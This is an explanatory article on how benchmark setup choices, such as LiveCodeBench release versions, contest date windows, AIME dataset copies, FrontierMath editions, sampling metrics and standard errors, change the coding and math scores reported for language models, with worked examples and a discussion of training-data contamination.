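# How evaluation setup changes reported scores on coding and math reasoning benchmarks

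## What a reported benchmark score consists of

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, and AI developers use benchmarks to compare language models. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, the score is usually the percentage of problems the model solved. Developers publish scores when they release a model (self-reported scores), and independent evaluators publish their own. Both tend to give the benchmark's name prominently and the details of the test less prominently, if at all, so two scores under the same benchmark name can come from rather different tests.

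Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B model has two reported scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 70.7. A few months later, Alibaba's Qwen team released a successor, and the comparison table on the successor's page lists the old model at 55.7. Both scores are for the old model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

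The two scores cover mostly or entirely different problems. The 70.7 is for contest problems from October 2024 to February 2025, and the 55.7 is for problems from February to May 2025. The limit on answer length may also have changed. The first document caps answers at 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the second allows 81,920 for coding tasks. It's unclear whether the longer limit applied to the old model, because several of its other scores are identical in both documents, which suggests that Qwen copied at least some of its scores from the earlier runs. A reader who saw only the 70.7 and the 55.7 might think that the model had got worse.

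### The parts of a score

A reported benchmark score depends on the set of problems, the prompt, the model and its settings, whether the model may run code, the number of attempts, the grader, and the averaging method. The harness is the software, together with its settings, that gives the model the problems, collects its answers and grades them.

Evaluators often write their own harness, even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public code libraries implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The prompt wording differed in all four, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Other model settings include the cap on answer length and, for many recent models, the level of reasoning effort. Epoch AI also counts the company that serves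 the model as part of the setup, since some providers cut answers off earlier than they advertise.

The prompt can differ between scores in the same report. LiveCodeBench's standard prompt addresses the model as an expert Python programmer and adds, "You will NOT return anything except for the program". The Qwen team used this prompt for the model's ordinary mode but deleted that restriction for thinking mode, so that the model could reason more freely. Both results appear in the team's report as "LiveCodeBench v5".

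In the simplest coding setup, the model writes a program and gets no feedback from running it. Other setups return execution feedback (the output or error messages from a candidate program) and let the model revise before it gives a final answer. LiveCodeBench has a separate task of this kind, called self-repair. Tests on whole software repositories need a scaffold, the part of a harness that uses tools, prompts and a control loop to let a model act in several steps.

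### How a LiveCodeBench problem is built

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a largely automatic process in which software collects problems from contests on three websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. One problem is to write a function that takes a list of positive integers, finds the numbers that occur most often, and returns the total number of times they occur. For the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 the answer is 4, because 3 and 4 occur twice each. A program that returns 2 is wrong because it counts the distinct numbers instead of their occurrences.

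The problem statement comes with public tests, which are a few example inputs and outputs that the contestant or model can see. Hidden private tests determine whether a program counts as correct. A program must pass every test, about 17 per problem on average, so one that fails a single test gets no credit. Jain and colleagues drop problems that contain images. They also try to filter out problems with several acceptable outputs, because a grader that compares against one expected output would fail correct programs.

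The source of the private tests differs across the three sites. AtCoder makes its hidden tests available, and the benchmark uses them directly. LeetCode does not, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write small programs that generate both random inputs and awkward cases. They checked these inputs against solutions known to be correct. For some recent LeetCode problems, they also added tests that had caused submissions to fail on the site. Codeforces shows long tests only in part, so they built input generators for its problems semi-automatically. Because the private tests for many problems are reconstructions, a program that passes them could still fail on the original site.

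Every problem also has a source site, a contest date and a difficulty label of easy, medium or hard. LeetCode supplies its own labels. For AtCoder, the researchers use the site's numerical ratings: below 200 is easy, 200 to 400 is medium, and 400 to 500 is hard. They use only AtCoder's beginner contests and exclude problems rated above 500, so a "hard" AtCoder problem is hard by the standards of a beginner contest. One 511-problem edition has 267 problems from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Of these, 182 are easy, 206 are medium and 123 are hard. The headline score is an average over that mix, which changes with the selection of problems.

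The strongest models now score near the top of the scale on *LiveCodeBench*. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.52% in the ranking by Vals AI, an independent evaluator. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

### How an AIME problem is graded

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest that the Mathematical Association of America runs for strong US school students. Each paper has 15 questions to be done in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, which gives AI evaluators 30 problems. The harness compares the final integer in the model's output with the official answer, so grading requires no tests or judgement about the reasoning. To make that integer easy to find, Qwen recommends a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer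 in a box.

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, a score can move only in steps of 3.3 points. Qwen3-235B-A22B's reported 81.5 falls between two of these steps because the Qwen team sampled 64 answers to every problem and averaged over all 1,920.

### Training cutoff and contamination

Once a programming or math contest ends, people post the problems and their solutions online, and developers train models on text and code from the web. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a solution from that data, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 problems of their HumanEval benchmark by hand because they had trained on code from GitHub, where more than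 ten public repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems. With LiveCodeBench, an evaluator can restrict the test to problems from contests held after the model's training cutoff, the date at which the developer says its training data ends. Where a developer publishes no cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. Outsiders usually can't check a published cutoff against the data.

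### One attempt or many

A model's answers are partly random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Four measures handle this differently, and their names are easy to confuse.

Pass@1 is the expected share of problems that a single attempt solves. An evaluator can estimate it from one run or use avg@k, the mean score over k independent attempts per problem. A larger k makes avg@k more stable but doesn't tend to raise it. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so it can rise but not fall as k increases. Avg@64 and pass@64 can therefore differ widely even when they are computed from the same answers. Cons@k is the score when the harness submits the most common answer among k attempts.

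Pass@k needs some care to estimate. The obvious method is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n contain no correct one. If fewer than k attempts are wrong, it is zero and the problem counts as fully solved. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain average.

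Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased low. With 3 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, this estimate is 83.2%, while the unbiased formula gives 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the unbiased formula has two conditions. The attempts must be independent draws from the model, and the number of attempts, n, should be reasonably large relative to k. The paper's main criticism is of using the number of test cases for a single program as n, which breaks the first condition.

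Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four mathematics problems. (The numbers are invented.)

| Problem | Correct attempts | Most common answer | avg@10 | cons@10 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | right | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 of 10 | right; the wrong answers are scattered | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 3 of 10 | wrong; one error occurs five times | 30% | 0% | 100% |
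| D | 0 of 10 | wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score** | | | **40%** | **50%** | **75%** |

The same forty answers can be correctly reported as a score of 40%, 50% or 75%, depending on what is measured. A user who asks once should expect 40%. A user who asks ten times and takes the most common reply gets 50%, using ten times the compute. The 75% is harder to interpret, because a user would have to know which of the ten attempts is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k, the metric behind this score, as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Cons@k, which takes the most common answer, needs no oracle, but the harness must be able to match answers with one another. This is trivial for AIME integers and awkward for programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text.

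### The standard error of a score

Even with every part of the setup fixed, a score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar problems. If a model gets one attempt at each of n problems and solves a share p of them, the standard error is

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Take a model that scores 80%. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME the standard error is 7.3 points, and the interval runs from about 66% to 94%. On 1,055 problems, the size of LiveCodeBench's release_v6 according to NVIDIA's *LiveCodeBench* package, the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval runs from about 78% to 82%. The approximation is poor for small sets near the ceiling. A model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error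 of zero, which can't be right.

This error covers the choice of problems: another year's AIME might have suited the model better or worse. Sampling the model's answers adds a second source, since the same model on the same problems can score differently tomorrow. Miller separates the two. With K attempts per problem, the squared standard error is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance in the model's success rate from problem to problem, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. For K = 1, V and W add up to p(1 − p), so the simple formula already contains both. More attempts shrink W/K and leave V alone.

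In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across problems from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 30 such problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 5.4 with 64, and no number of attempts brings it below 5.3. An evaluator who treated the 1,920 answers as separate problems would report 1.1 points. Miller warns against this mistake because answers to the same question are not independent draws. Repeated attempts help much more with the narrower question of whether a rerun on the same 30 problems would give about the same score. The standard error for that question depends only on W, and it falls from 7.5 points with one attempt per problem to 0.9 with 64.

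## Choosing the release version of the problem set

A standard error is calculated for a fixed set of problems, but benchmark maintainers add, correct and remove problems, and other people upload copies with small changes. An evaluator has to choose a version before running anything, and often accepts a default.

### The LiveCodeBench releases

Jain and colleagues publish LiveCodeBench in numbered releases. They are cumulative: each contains every problem in the release before it, plus the new additions.

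| Release | Contest dates | Problems | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| release_v1 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 400 | |
| release_v2 | May 2023 to May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| release_v3 | May 2023 to July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| release_v4 | May 2023 to September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| release_v5 | May 2023 to January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| release_v6 | May 2023 to April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

As of July 2026, Jain and colleagues had listed no LiveCodeBench release after release_v6, so the benchmark's newest problems are from April 2025.

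The evaluation code takes the release as an option. If the evaluator doesn't set it, the code uses release_latest, which grows with every update. The same command ran 880 problems when release_v5 was the newest and runs 1,055 now. EvalScope's *Live-Code-Bench* page describes a separate harness whose release_latest subset also has 1,055 problems, with no date limits unless the evaluator adds them.

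After a problem set is updated, an evaluator can keep a model's old answers and run the model only on the new problems. This saves computing time, but if the developer has changed the model behind the same name in the meantime, the score combines answers from two different models.

The code also accepts slices. The tag "v5" selects only the 167 problems added in the fifth release, and "v4_v5" selects the 268 added in the fourth and fifth releases combined. "release_v5" therefore has 713 more problems than "v5". The introduction on the project's front page still gave the size as 400 problems when the list of releases further down had reached 880.

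A slice corresponds only roughly to a date window. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, uses the slices v4 to v6. These contain 443 problems, which matches the additions in the table (101 + 167 + 175), but the contest dates go back to August 2023, so Jain and colleagues evidently added some older problems in later releases.

### Four sets of problems called "v6"

Papers usually shorten the name to "LiveCodeBench v6", a label they have used for at least four different sets of problems. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on merging separately trained models, uses it for the whole release of 1,055 problems. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses it for only the 175 problems that the sixth release added, which date from January to April 2025. The tag v6 in the official code selects the same 175 problems, so this is the more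 literal reading.

Others apply the label to a date window. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model of that name, "v6" stands for 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* has the same label, window and count. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) starts the window in February 2025 instead, which leaves 131 problems. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) also has 131 problems but describes them more precisely, as those in the sixth release from February to April 2025. It gives the origin of the choice as well, a model card for one of Qwen's 2025 models. The 55.7 that Qwen lists for Qwen3-235B-A22B is for a February-to-May window too, so it probably rests on the same 131 problems. (Windows that end in "May" seem to stop at May 1, and the release has nothing after April.)

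The same date window can contain different numbers of problems in different releases. *PromptCoT 2.0* uses "v5" for 279 problems from August 2024 to February 2025. The sixth release adds 175 problems, for a total of 454. Only 131 of the 175 are from February 2025 or later, so the other 44 must be from January. A window from August 2024 to the end of January 2025 therefore contains 279 problems in release_v5 and 323 in release_v6, and readers cannot tell which set a paper used if it states only the dates.

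### How the choice changes the score

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80% of the 880 problems in release_v5 and 60% of the 175 added afterwards. It solves 704 + 105 = 809 of the 1,055 problems in total, so it scores 76.7% on the full release but 60% on the 175 newer problems. An evaluator could report either number as "LiveCodeBench v6" without miscalculating.

The same example also covers the other two sets if the model's success rate is uniform across the old problems and uniform across the new ones.

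| Set called "v6" | Problems | Used in | Score of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1,055 | Zhong and colleagues | 76.7% |
| August 2024 to May 2025 | 454 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nous Research | 72.3% |
| Only the additions | 175 | *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* | 60% |
| February to May 2025 | 131 | *PromptCoT 2.0*, *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* | 60% |

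In general, if a is the score on the first 880 problems and b is the score on the 175 additions, then

full score = (880a + 175b) / 1,055,

or roughly 0.83a + 0.17b. A model that does ten points better on the new problems gains only 1.7 points on the full release. The old problems dominate the cumulative score, and they are also the ones that models are most likely to have met in training. Nous Research, for example, trained its model on LiveCodeBench problems from before July 31, 2024. Of the 1,055 problems in release_v6, 601 fall outside its 454-problem test window, so someone who ran the model on the default release could be testing it largely on its own training data.

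A reader with scores on both full releases can solve the formula for b:

b = (1,055 × score on release_v6 − 880 × score on release_v5) / 175.

With scores of 76.7% and 80%, the formula gives back the 60%. But it magnifies errors. If a different prompt moved the release_v6 score by one point, the estimate of b would move by six points. The formula is only worth using when both scores come from the same setup, and preferably from the same answers.

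Scores on LiveCodeBench can drop on newer problems because later contests are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which looks for falls in success rate after a model's training cutoff, corrects for this with a control group of models whose cutoffs lie after all the test problems. If those models also do worse on the later problems, the change in difficulty is responsible. The official per-problem results cover 713 problems for some models and up to 1,055 for others, so the study keeps only the problems that all of its models have in common.

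However, a score on only the fresh problems is less precise because there are fewer of them. With one attempt per problem, the standard error for the invented model is 1.3 points on the full release, 3.7 on the 175 additions and 4.3 on the 131-problem window.

### Copies of the AIME

Each year's 30 AIME problems are fixed and have no release versions, but several people have uploaded their own copies to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The copies differ in how they handle the diagrams that come with some problems. Some describe them in Asymptote or TikZ, languages for specifying a drawing as text, so that a model that can't process images still gets the points and labels. Others leave diagrams out.

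Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured how much this matters. They compared three copies of each year's problems.

| Copy | Treatment of figures |
|---|---|
| simplescaling/aime24_figures | described in Asymptote |
| simplescaling/aime24_nofigures | described in Asymptote, but omitted if the solution doesn't need them |
| HuggingFaceH4/aime_2024 | no description |
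| simplescaling/aime25_figures | described in Asymptote |
| simplescaling/aime25_nofigures | described in Asymptote, but omitted if the solution doesn't need them |
| yentinglin/aime_2025 | described in TikZ |

The main experiments used four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these small open models by training Qwen models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and kept the prompt, sampling settings and hardware the same for every copy of the problem set. Scores differed between copies by up to 3.9 points, and the models usually did better with the complete figures.

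To see how far scores move by chance, the researchers also ran the standard configuration a second time, unchanged. On the two AIME sets, the repeat differed from the original by 0 to 1.4 points. The 3.9-point difference is the largest of 16 or more comparisons, so a typical effect is smaller, and one repeat per model gives only a rough estimate of chance variation. But 3.9 points is nearly three times the largest difference between identical runs, and on a 30-problem test it equals a little more than one problem.

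One attempt per problem is too few to detect an effect of this size. Single runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 scored as low as 20.0 and as high as 43.3. It's also unclear how well the result applies to stronger models. The four models averaged between 24% and 72% in the standard configuration, and a model that solves nearly all 30 problems has less room to lose points over a missing diagram.

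### The two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists editions of 119, 147, 180 and 197 problems before the set reached 300 in February 2025. OpenAI paid for the work and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns those 300 problems and has access to all but 50 of them.

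In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, with a FrontierMath score above 25%. On April 18, 2025, after the model's release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. Crouse (2025) described the gap in *OpenAI's o3*, written for the news site TechRepublic.

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 on different editions of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI used the 180 problems of frontiermath-2024-11-26, while Epoch AI used the 290 problems of frontiermath-2025-02-28-private, which leaves out ten problems that Epoch AI has made public. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute (the computation a model spends on producing its answers). The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* cites the ARC Prize Foundation,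 which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release. The foundation described the public o3 as a different model, with less compute than the one it had tested.

These differences all occur together, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. They do limit how much the choice of problems can explain. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If all 180 carried over into the 300, a model that still solved those 45 and none of the added problems would score 15.5% on the 290-problem test, or 12% if the ten excluded public problems were all among the 45. Both figures are above 10%, even though they assume that o3 failed every added problem. So the new edition probably accounts for only part of the gap, unless Epoch AI dropped many of the original 180.

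Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He wrote that Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant, but that it might reflect extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding or majority voting. The lower score agrees with Epoch AI's April result. If OpenAI ran both tests on the same 180 problems, which seems likely, then something other than the problems changed the score by at least 15 points.

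Epoch AI's limit on answer length may have contributed. In November 2025 the organization raised its token budget tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, because models kept reaching the limit, so the earlier limit was about 100,000. It isn't clear how often o3 reached it.

The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported 32% for the model at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI obtained 11%. Epoch AI's published setup also lets models run Python, so tool access probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

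### Corrected editions of FrontierMath

Epoch AI has changed FrontierMath several times since the o3 dispute. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems of Tier 4, an extra set of 50 especially hard problems. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran only that problem for models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved both problems. Each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points, since the private Tier 4 set had 48 problems.

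After these fixes, Epoch AI raised the benchmark's version number to 1.1.4. Some earlier version changes did not involve the problems. Version 1.1.0 marked the larger token budget, and 1.1.2 updated the underlying evaluation software.

Epoch AI later made a much larger correction. In May 2026, it disclosed in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose after human checking. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released on June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The second version has 338 problems, 295 of them in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

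*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose for all models, as one would expect if faulty problems had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the record on the organization's combined index of mathematics benchmarks by September 16, 2026.

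The 10% score for o3 is from the first version. The direction of change from 10% to 87% is clear, but the 77-point difference doesn't measure progress alone, because some of it comes from the corrections and probably some from the larger token budget. For models a few points apart, comparing scores across the two versions would be useless without a rerun.

### What a version label must state

A usable label gives the benchmark's name, the release, the number of problems, the date range and the state of any corrections. For Nous Research's test, the label could be "LiveCodeBench release_v6, 454 of 1,055 problems, contests from August 1, 2024 to May 1, 2025, errata as of the download date". The last item matters because Jain and colleagues keep a public list of faulty tests and of problems that software can't grade properly.

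The quickest way to tell which problem set was used is to check the number of problems. The four sets called "v6", for example, have 1,055, 454, 175 and 131. The count also shows when a score leaves out some problems. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 on a random sample of 100 problems from the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, because the service that hosted the model kept returning errors. OpenAI has reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test on software repositories.

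Versions of a problem set can differ in wording but have the same number of problems. Every copy of a year's AIME has 30 problems, and Tier 4 had 48 private problems both before and after the January 2026 repairs. The evaluator then has to name the exact copy and its revision. Epoch AI uses dated names such as frontiermath-2025-02-28-private and a version number such as 1.1.4. For an AIME copy, the equivalent is the full dataset name and the date or revision of the download.

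## Choosing the date window

After choosing a LiveCodeBench release, an evaluator can use the contest dates to select which of its problems to score. A later start date excludes more of the problems that may have been in a model's training data, but it also leaves fewer problems to score, which makes the result less precise.

### From training cutoff to window

The window for a single model starts at its training cutoff. To compare several models, the evaluator uses the latest of their cutoffs for all of them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* lists cutoffs of May 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, July 2024 for DeepSeek-V3-0324, September 2024 for GPT-5 and December 2024 for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-0905. An evaluator could test GPT-5-Mini alone on problems from June 2024 onwards, but a comparison of all four models has to start in January 2025, which leaves the last four months of release_v6.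 If each model kept its own window, GPT-5-Mini would be tested on seven more months of contests than Kimi-K2-0905, and a difference in their scores might only reflect how hard those extra contests were.

Training cutoffs are approximate. For GPT-4o, Jain and colleagues use November 2023, while *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses October. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues note in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff. Leaving a margin between the cutoff and the start of the date window helps. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tests models only on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoff. The same margin on LiveCodeBench would remove about 44 problems, the average for one month of release_v6.

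For a model with published weights, the release date is a firmer limit than the training cutoff, since the weights can't contain anything written after the developer published them. Using the release date also leaves fewer problems to test on, because models usually come out months after their training data ends.

### Windows in published reports

The date windows that developers and researchers state differ mostly in their start dates. The last column below gives the standard error for a model that solves 80% of the problems with one attempt at each.

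| Report | Window | Problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, main comparison | September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 2.1 points |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | October 2024 to February 2025 | not stated | |
| *PromptCoT 2.0*, "v5" | August 2024 to February 2025 | 279 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen's page for the successor to Qwen3-235B-A22B | February to May 2025 | probably 131 | 3.5 points |
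| Nous Research, NousCoder-14B | August 2024 to May 2025 | 454 | 1.9 points |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) | August 2024 to May 2025 | 454 | 1.9 points |
| Zhong and colleagues (2026) | whole of release_v6 | 1,055 | 1.2 points |

Starting the test window in August 2024 excludes the LiveCodeBench problems that Nous Research used to train NousCoder-14B. Whether the model was exposed to later problems through general web data depends on the training cutoff of the model that Nous Research started from.

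Zhong and colleagues apply no lower date limit, but the omission matters less for their comparison than for most because they test different ways of training the same small Qwen3 model. The model scores 22.7 before this training and 35.7 after ordinary training in a single subject. Their own method raises the score to 42.3 when they combine code with mathematics. Any contest solutions in Qwen's original training data were available to all the variants, so contamination probably explains little of the difference between them. The 42.3 is less useful for comparison with another developer's model.

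### The cost of a narrow window

Suppose the latest cutoff leaves only 80 problems, a little under two months of contests at LiveCodeBench's average rate. For a model that solves 80% of them, the standard error is

sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 80) = 0.045,

or 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 89%. Halving the error takes four times as many problems, so the evaluator would need 320 problems, or about seven months.

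A common window recovers some of this precision, because two models that face the same problems tend to fail on the same hard ones. Let b be the share of problems that only model A solves and c the share that only model B solves. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then

sqrt((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

If model A solves 64 of the 80 problems in the common window and model B solves 58, with 10 solved only by A and 4 only by B, the difference is 7.5 points with a standard error of 4.6. If the models had earned the same scores on two separate sets of 80 problems, the standard error would have been 6.7. Even with the common window, the difference is less than two standard errors, so 80 problems aren't enough to reliably tell these two models apart.

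Narrow windows also make it easier to pick a flattering one. If two models are equally good and someone compares them on five non-overlapping windows, the favoured model has a 12% chance (1 − 0.975⁵) of leading by more than 1.96 standard errors in at least one window.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckerBench*, guard against this by using dates and task descriptions to fix the windows before they look at any outcome. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in which an AI agent writes a static-analysis checker, a program that scans source code for a particular kind of flaw. Each task comes from a publicly catalogued vulnerability (CVE). The researchers start with half-year windows and merge neighbouring ones until each contains at least 20 distinct vulnerabilities, but no window may cross a model's release date. If a smaller group remains, they report it with its size but don't fit a trend to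 it. They report the number of tasks and a 95% confidence interval for every window.

Dating a vulnerability is harder than dating a contest problem. One entry in the benchmark appeared in the CVE catalogue on June 3, 2026, but the developers had publicly merged the fix on May 27. A model could therefore be released after the solution was public but before the official publication. For 48 of the 300 tasks, the catalogue entry includes a public event that predates the entry. Under the protocol, a task is left unclassified if nobody can establish when the information became public.

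The protocol doesn't yet give a clean comparison of all seven models in the study. The newest vulnerability dates from June 26, 2026, and the newest model from August 28. Only three tasks are newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and only one is newer than GLM-5.2, which is far too few for a score.

### The original LiveCodeBench evidence

The early evidence for date windows came from models that are now old. Jain and colleagues plotted monthly scores on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to February 2024. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did much worse on problems published after August than on earlier ones. Its base version, before any instruction training, fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones, which suggests that the contest problems were already in the pretraining data. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023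 onwards. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of those published later.

Harder contests probably don't explain the drops in DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores. The drops came at different times, each close to the model's release or cutoff. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Mistral Large showed no drastic change over the same months. If LeetCode had set much harder problems in September 2023, those models should have done worse too. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed higher scores on the July and August contests and raised the possibility of contamination.

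The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode. AtCoder scores were fairly stable from month to month, except possibly in May and June 2023. Since LeetCode supplied 235 of the 511 problems in that edition, a 20-point fall there would lower the combined score by only 9.2 points if results on the other sites stayed the same. A breakdown by site can therefore reveal contamination that is harder to see in the combined score.

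Jain and colleagues started their main comparison in September 2023. This removed 162 problems but barely changed the mix of difficulty labels, with hard problems making up 25% of the window and 24% of the full set. The start date is late enough for the DeepSeek models but about two months too early for GPT-4o, so some of the problems in GPT-4o's score may have been in its training data.

Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems published between 2010 and 2023. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how often the training data might include it. Among problems from before GPT-4's cutoff of September 2021, the model passed more test cases on those with more mentions, after adjusting for difficulty. Among later problems, this association disappeared. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a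 fall in the average score, because harder contests would lower the average but wouldn't by themselves explain why the association disappeared. However, newer problems have had less time to collect mentions, which could also obscure the association.

### Why a drop does not prove contamination

A score can fall after the cutoff even when the model has seen none of the test questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows this with five models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The study keeps only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data, and divides them into an earlier and a later half. The score is the improvement in squared error over a forecast by a human crowd. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The study attributes this to recency, because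 a model has more information about the period near its cutoff and that information becomes outdated. When all five models are tested on the same short window, from March to July 2026, the differences shrink to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none is significant.

Staleness probably matters less for programming contests than for world events, because algorithm problems rarely depend on the news. Changes in difficulty matter more. The evaluator sees only one score on each side of the cutoff, and the difference between them may have several causes.

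The study also proves that dates and scores alone can't establish how much leaked solutions inflated a model's score. It assumes only that leaked solutions don't lower the average score and that problems from after the cutoff can't have leaked. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems from before its cutoff. Leaked solutions could have added anywhere from 0 to 70 points, and the score on later problems doesn't narrow that range without a further assumption about how the two periods compare. Testing more problems doesn't narrow it either. For the same reason, a model whose score stays level across the cutoff may still be contaminated.

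### Separating leakage from harder contests

The missing assumption can come from other models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses control models with cutoffs after the newest LiveCodeBench problem. These models may have seen every problem, but they are still useful because the tested model's cutoff should not affect their scores.

The calculation uses problems from 160 days before the cutoff to 160 days after it. For GPT-4o, that gives about 207 problems before and 194 after. The excess drop is the model's fall in score from the first period to the second, minus the controls' fall. If a model falls from 60% to 45% while the controls fall from 80% to 74%, the excess drop is 15 − 6 = 9 points.

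| Model | Cutoff | Excess drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | 9.0 points | excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | April 2024 | 9.5 | excludes zero |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

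The first two results use scores published by the LiveCodeBench project. As a check, the study repeats the calculation with incorrect cutoff dates, such as July 2024 for GPT-4o. For both models, only the true cutoff gives a significant excess drop. GPT-4o's result also holds when the study compares problems of similar difficulty. Claude's excess drop shrinks to 7.9 points in that comparison, with an interval that just includes zero, so the evidence for Claude is weaker.

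For the four newer models, the study generated one answer per problem and graded the answers itself. None of these models shows a clear sign of leakage at its cutoff. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has significant excess drops at April and May 2024 but not at its documented cutoff in July, which might mean that it was trained on solutions from that spring. Leakage can't explain GPT-5's negative result, which suggests that GPT-5 and the controls responded differently to the later problems for some other reason. If so, the method doesn't work for that comparison.

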